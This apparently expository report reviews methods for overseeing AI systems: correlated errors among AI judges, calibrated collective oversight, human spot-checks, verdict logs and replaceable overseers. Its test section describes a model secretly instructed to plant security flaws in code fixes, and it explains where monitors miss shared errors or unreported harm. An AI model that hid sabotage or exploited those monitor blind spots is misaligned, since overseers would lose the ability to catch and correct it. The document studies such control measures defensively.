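Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

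Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker, small open models raised this to 3.8. Accuracy improved less consistently. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time on the main test, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok trio. On a test about the safety of answers, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the trio 68.0%.

### Accuracy against variety

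A developer may have to choose between a more accurate second overseer and a more unusual one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two overseers both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, it simplifies to

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The researchers tested 15 open models on true and false claims. In one version of the test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. If two overseers each accepted 10% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time with the same-family correlation and 3.3% with the different-family correlation. Two overseers from the same family that each accepted only 5% would reduce this to 2.0%.

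The measured benefit of mixing model families was just as modest. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing particular pairs than by looking at who made the models.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. The researchers asked models separately about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two overseers both accept both claims, they share at least one error. If both accept only the false claim, they also share an error, but the check misses it because each overseer's answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues point out that this limitation is greatest for overseers trained to be consistent.

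### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overseers that are individually weak may still limit how often a stronger system does harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight, which adjusts the overseers' influence as results come in:

1. The main AI system proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score. One of the options is always a safe baseline, such as doing nothing.
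2. Each overseer scores every action.
3. The method adds up how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline. This sum is the action's penalty.
4. The system takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ sets how cautious it is.
5. After the action, someone reports whether it did harm. If it did, λ goes up, and if not, λ goes down slightly.

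Suppose an action has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 1.5, and the baseline has a usefulness of 0.3. At λ = 0.2, the action scores 0.6 and the system chooses it. At λ = 0.5, the action scores 0.15 and the system falls back on the baseline.

The adjustment in step 5 is

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm that the developer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful action, so the system settles at no more than about one harmful action in 20.

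The guarantee is that after t actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/t,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is the level at which the baseline always wins. If λ* were 2 and λ₀ were 0, the limit would be about 7.6% after 300 actions and 5.3% after 3,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

Overman and Bayati assume very little about the overseers, which may be small models or simple rules and need not be independent. But at least one of them has to score each risky action differently from the baseline. If the scores barely differ, λ has to rise very high, and the system gives up many useful actions. The penalty also counts differences in both directions, so the system may give up actions that the overseers consider safer than the baseline.

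The other two assumptions matter more. The baseline must be harmless, and a person or program must reliably report whether each action did harm. Random errors or short delays in these reports weaken the guarantee only slightly, but consistently missed harm does not average out, so the reporter becomes the new trust anchor. If the reporter misses half of the harm, the method could hold reported harm at 5% while the true rate is 10%.

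### Tests of the method

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes, with different amounts of effort, for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each fix after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

| Rule | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
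|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough fix (the baseline) | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated oversight, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated oversight, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but the 5% target halved the number of problems solved. The overseers seem to have contributed little. A developer who ignored them, using the most thorough fix in one randomly chosen case out of eleven and the baseline in the rest, would also have had a 5% rate of planted flaws and solved about 13.5% of the problems. The method solved 14.3%, a difference of two or three problems out of 300.

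The calibrated method compares more favourably with voting. The researchers let a majority vote adjust its own threshold to the same 5% target, then raised the share of sabotaged fixes from 20% to 80% without warning. During that phase, the vote let through 18.2% and the calibrated method let through 6.1%. In a version with OpenAI models, a single overseer kept the rate at 7.1% and ten kept it at 4.7%. Even one overseer came close, which fits the view that the method's performance depends mostly on the reports of harm.

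In one of two text-based adventure games, oversight reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of actions without lowering the score. In the other, violations fell from 30.0% to 12.0%, but the score also fell by about a fifth.

In all these tests, the method received reports of harm immediately. In the software test, the researchers knew where the flaws were because they had requested them. In real use, a hidden flaw might surface years later or never. Overman and Bayati also warn that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average and learns from harm that has already happened.

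### Random back-checks by people

People could repeat a random part of an AI overseer's work, as college staff did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat. If they re-check 10% of its verdicts and 20 of all the verdicts are false approvals, the chance that they come across at least one is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. With five false approvals it would be 41%, and with one only 10%. Back-checks are therefore good at finding an unreliable overseer and poor at finding a single disastrous mistake.

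The 88% figure holds only if people recognise every false approval they see. If they recognise only half, it falls to 64%. They should judge the work before they see the overseer's verdict, since people who have seen an AI's answer tend to look for evidence that it is right. The developer should also not know in advance which cases they will pick.

Skilled checkers may become scarce. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code. A company might have to pay some staff to keep working without AI so that they can still judge the AI's output.

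Failed checks also need consequences. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which staff must explain AI-written research without help. A failure would hold up every release that depends on the work. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. The same rules could apply when people find that an overseer has approved faulty work.

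### A public record of verdicts

A developer could publish every verdict in an append-only log, much as Certificate Transparency does for website certificates. Each entry would need a fingerprint of the work, the overseer's version and instructions, the verdict and the time. If the developer had to log every run, it could not quietly delete an embarrassing approval or rerun the overseer until it gave the desired answer.

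Such a log would be less useful for spotting false entries than the one for certificates, because no outsider knows in advance which programs an AI overseer should have approved, whereas a bank knows which certificates it ordered. The log would help mainly after someone found a fault. Investigators could look up which version of the overseer had approved the faulty work and re-examine everything else that version had approved.

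The log must also record who is accountable for each verdict. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that existing technical standards can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a person or company, along with records of the agent's decisions and a way to cancel its authority. They list a formal analysis of possible attacks and practical tests among their open questions, so it is unclear how well the scheme would withstand a dishonest operator.

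### A ready replacement

Removing an overseer is much easier if a substitute is ready. The Dutch government had no plan for replacing DigiNotar when it failed, and had to keep some certificates it no longer trusted. A developer whose only overseer turned out to be faulty might likewise keep using it, because the alternatives would be to stop work or continue without oversight.

To avoid this, the developer would have to run a second overseer on a sample of real cases, so that its error rate is known before it has to replace the first. The developer would also have to keep the work the first overseer approved, so that the second could judge it again, and a list of the models trained on the first overseer's verdicts. Those models may have to be retrained, which is far more expensive than switching overseers.

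Someone must also have the power to order the overseer's replacement. A browser maker can reject a certificate authority without the authority's consent, but at present only the developer can replace an overseer inside its own company. A regulator or large customer could demand that power in advance, with agreed grounds for using it, such as a set number of false approvals found in the back-checks.

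### Whether the regress ends

Each of these remedies adds someone else to trust. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list discussion of Wheeler's work, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust goes on forever, "until at some point you take something on blind faith". For example, the second compiler runs on an operating system, which runs on a chip.

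Wheeler replied that one can count such components as part of the "compiler" and test them too. Elsewhere he accepts that everyone has to trust others, and argues that the real problem with Thompson's attack was that nobody had a practical way to check. After his test, users still have to trust something, but an attacker has to corrupt several unrelated programs instead of one.

The same answer works for AI overseers. Suppose the top overseer approves 1% of dangerous work and an outside checker misses 20% of these errors. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of dangerous work gets through. A second outside checker of the same quality would reduce this to 0.04%. The last checker is still a trust anchor, but a false verdict now gets through only if all three fail on the same case.

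How many checkers to add depends on their cost. In this example, the first checker removes 0.8 percentage points of risk and the second only 0.16, though they may cost the same. If the checkers are similar models, each added one reduces risk even less for the same money. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the last four together added the equivalent of about 0.2 independent votes. Human checkers cost more, but the number of spot checks they make doesn't have to grow with the volume of work. If 1% of approvals are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false approval, whether the overseer has issued ten thousand verdicts or ten million.

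Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Anyone with the source code and a second compiler can repeat Wheeler's test, but an AI company may refuse to show outsiders its models or unreleased research. Some of that secrecy protects the public, for instance when the work concerns computer attacks. The company could publish fingerprints of the work and let a few vetted checkers see the originals. The checkers would have to draw the sample themselves from the complete log, because if the company chose it, it could leave out the false approvals and the calculations above would no longer be valid.

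If one company runs the overseers, keeps the log and employs the back-checkers, its management can override every check, however many internal ones it adds. This could happen under the White House accord.

Separate ownership protects against such orders but does little about shared blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google. To protect against both problems, a developer needs a check that it does not control and that does not depend on another language model, such as an outside engineer who runs the program and tries to break it.
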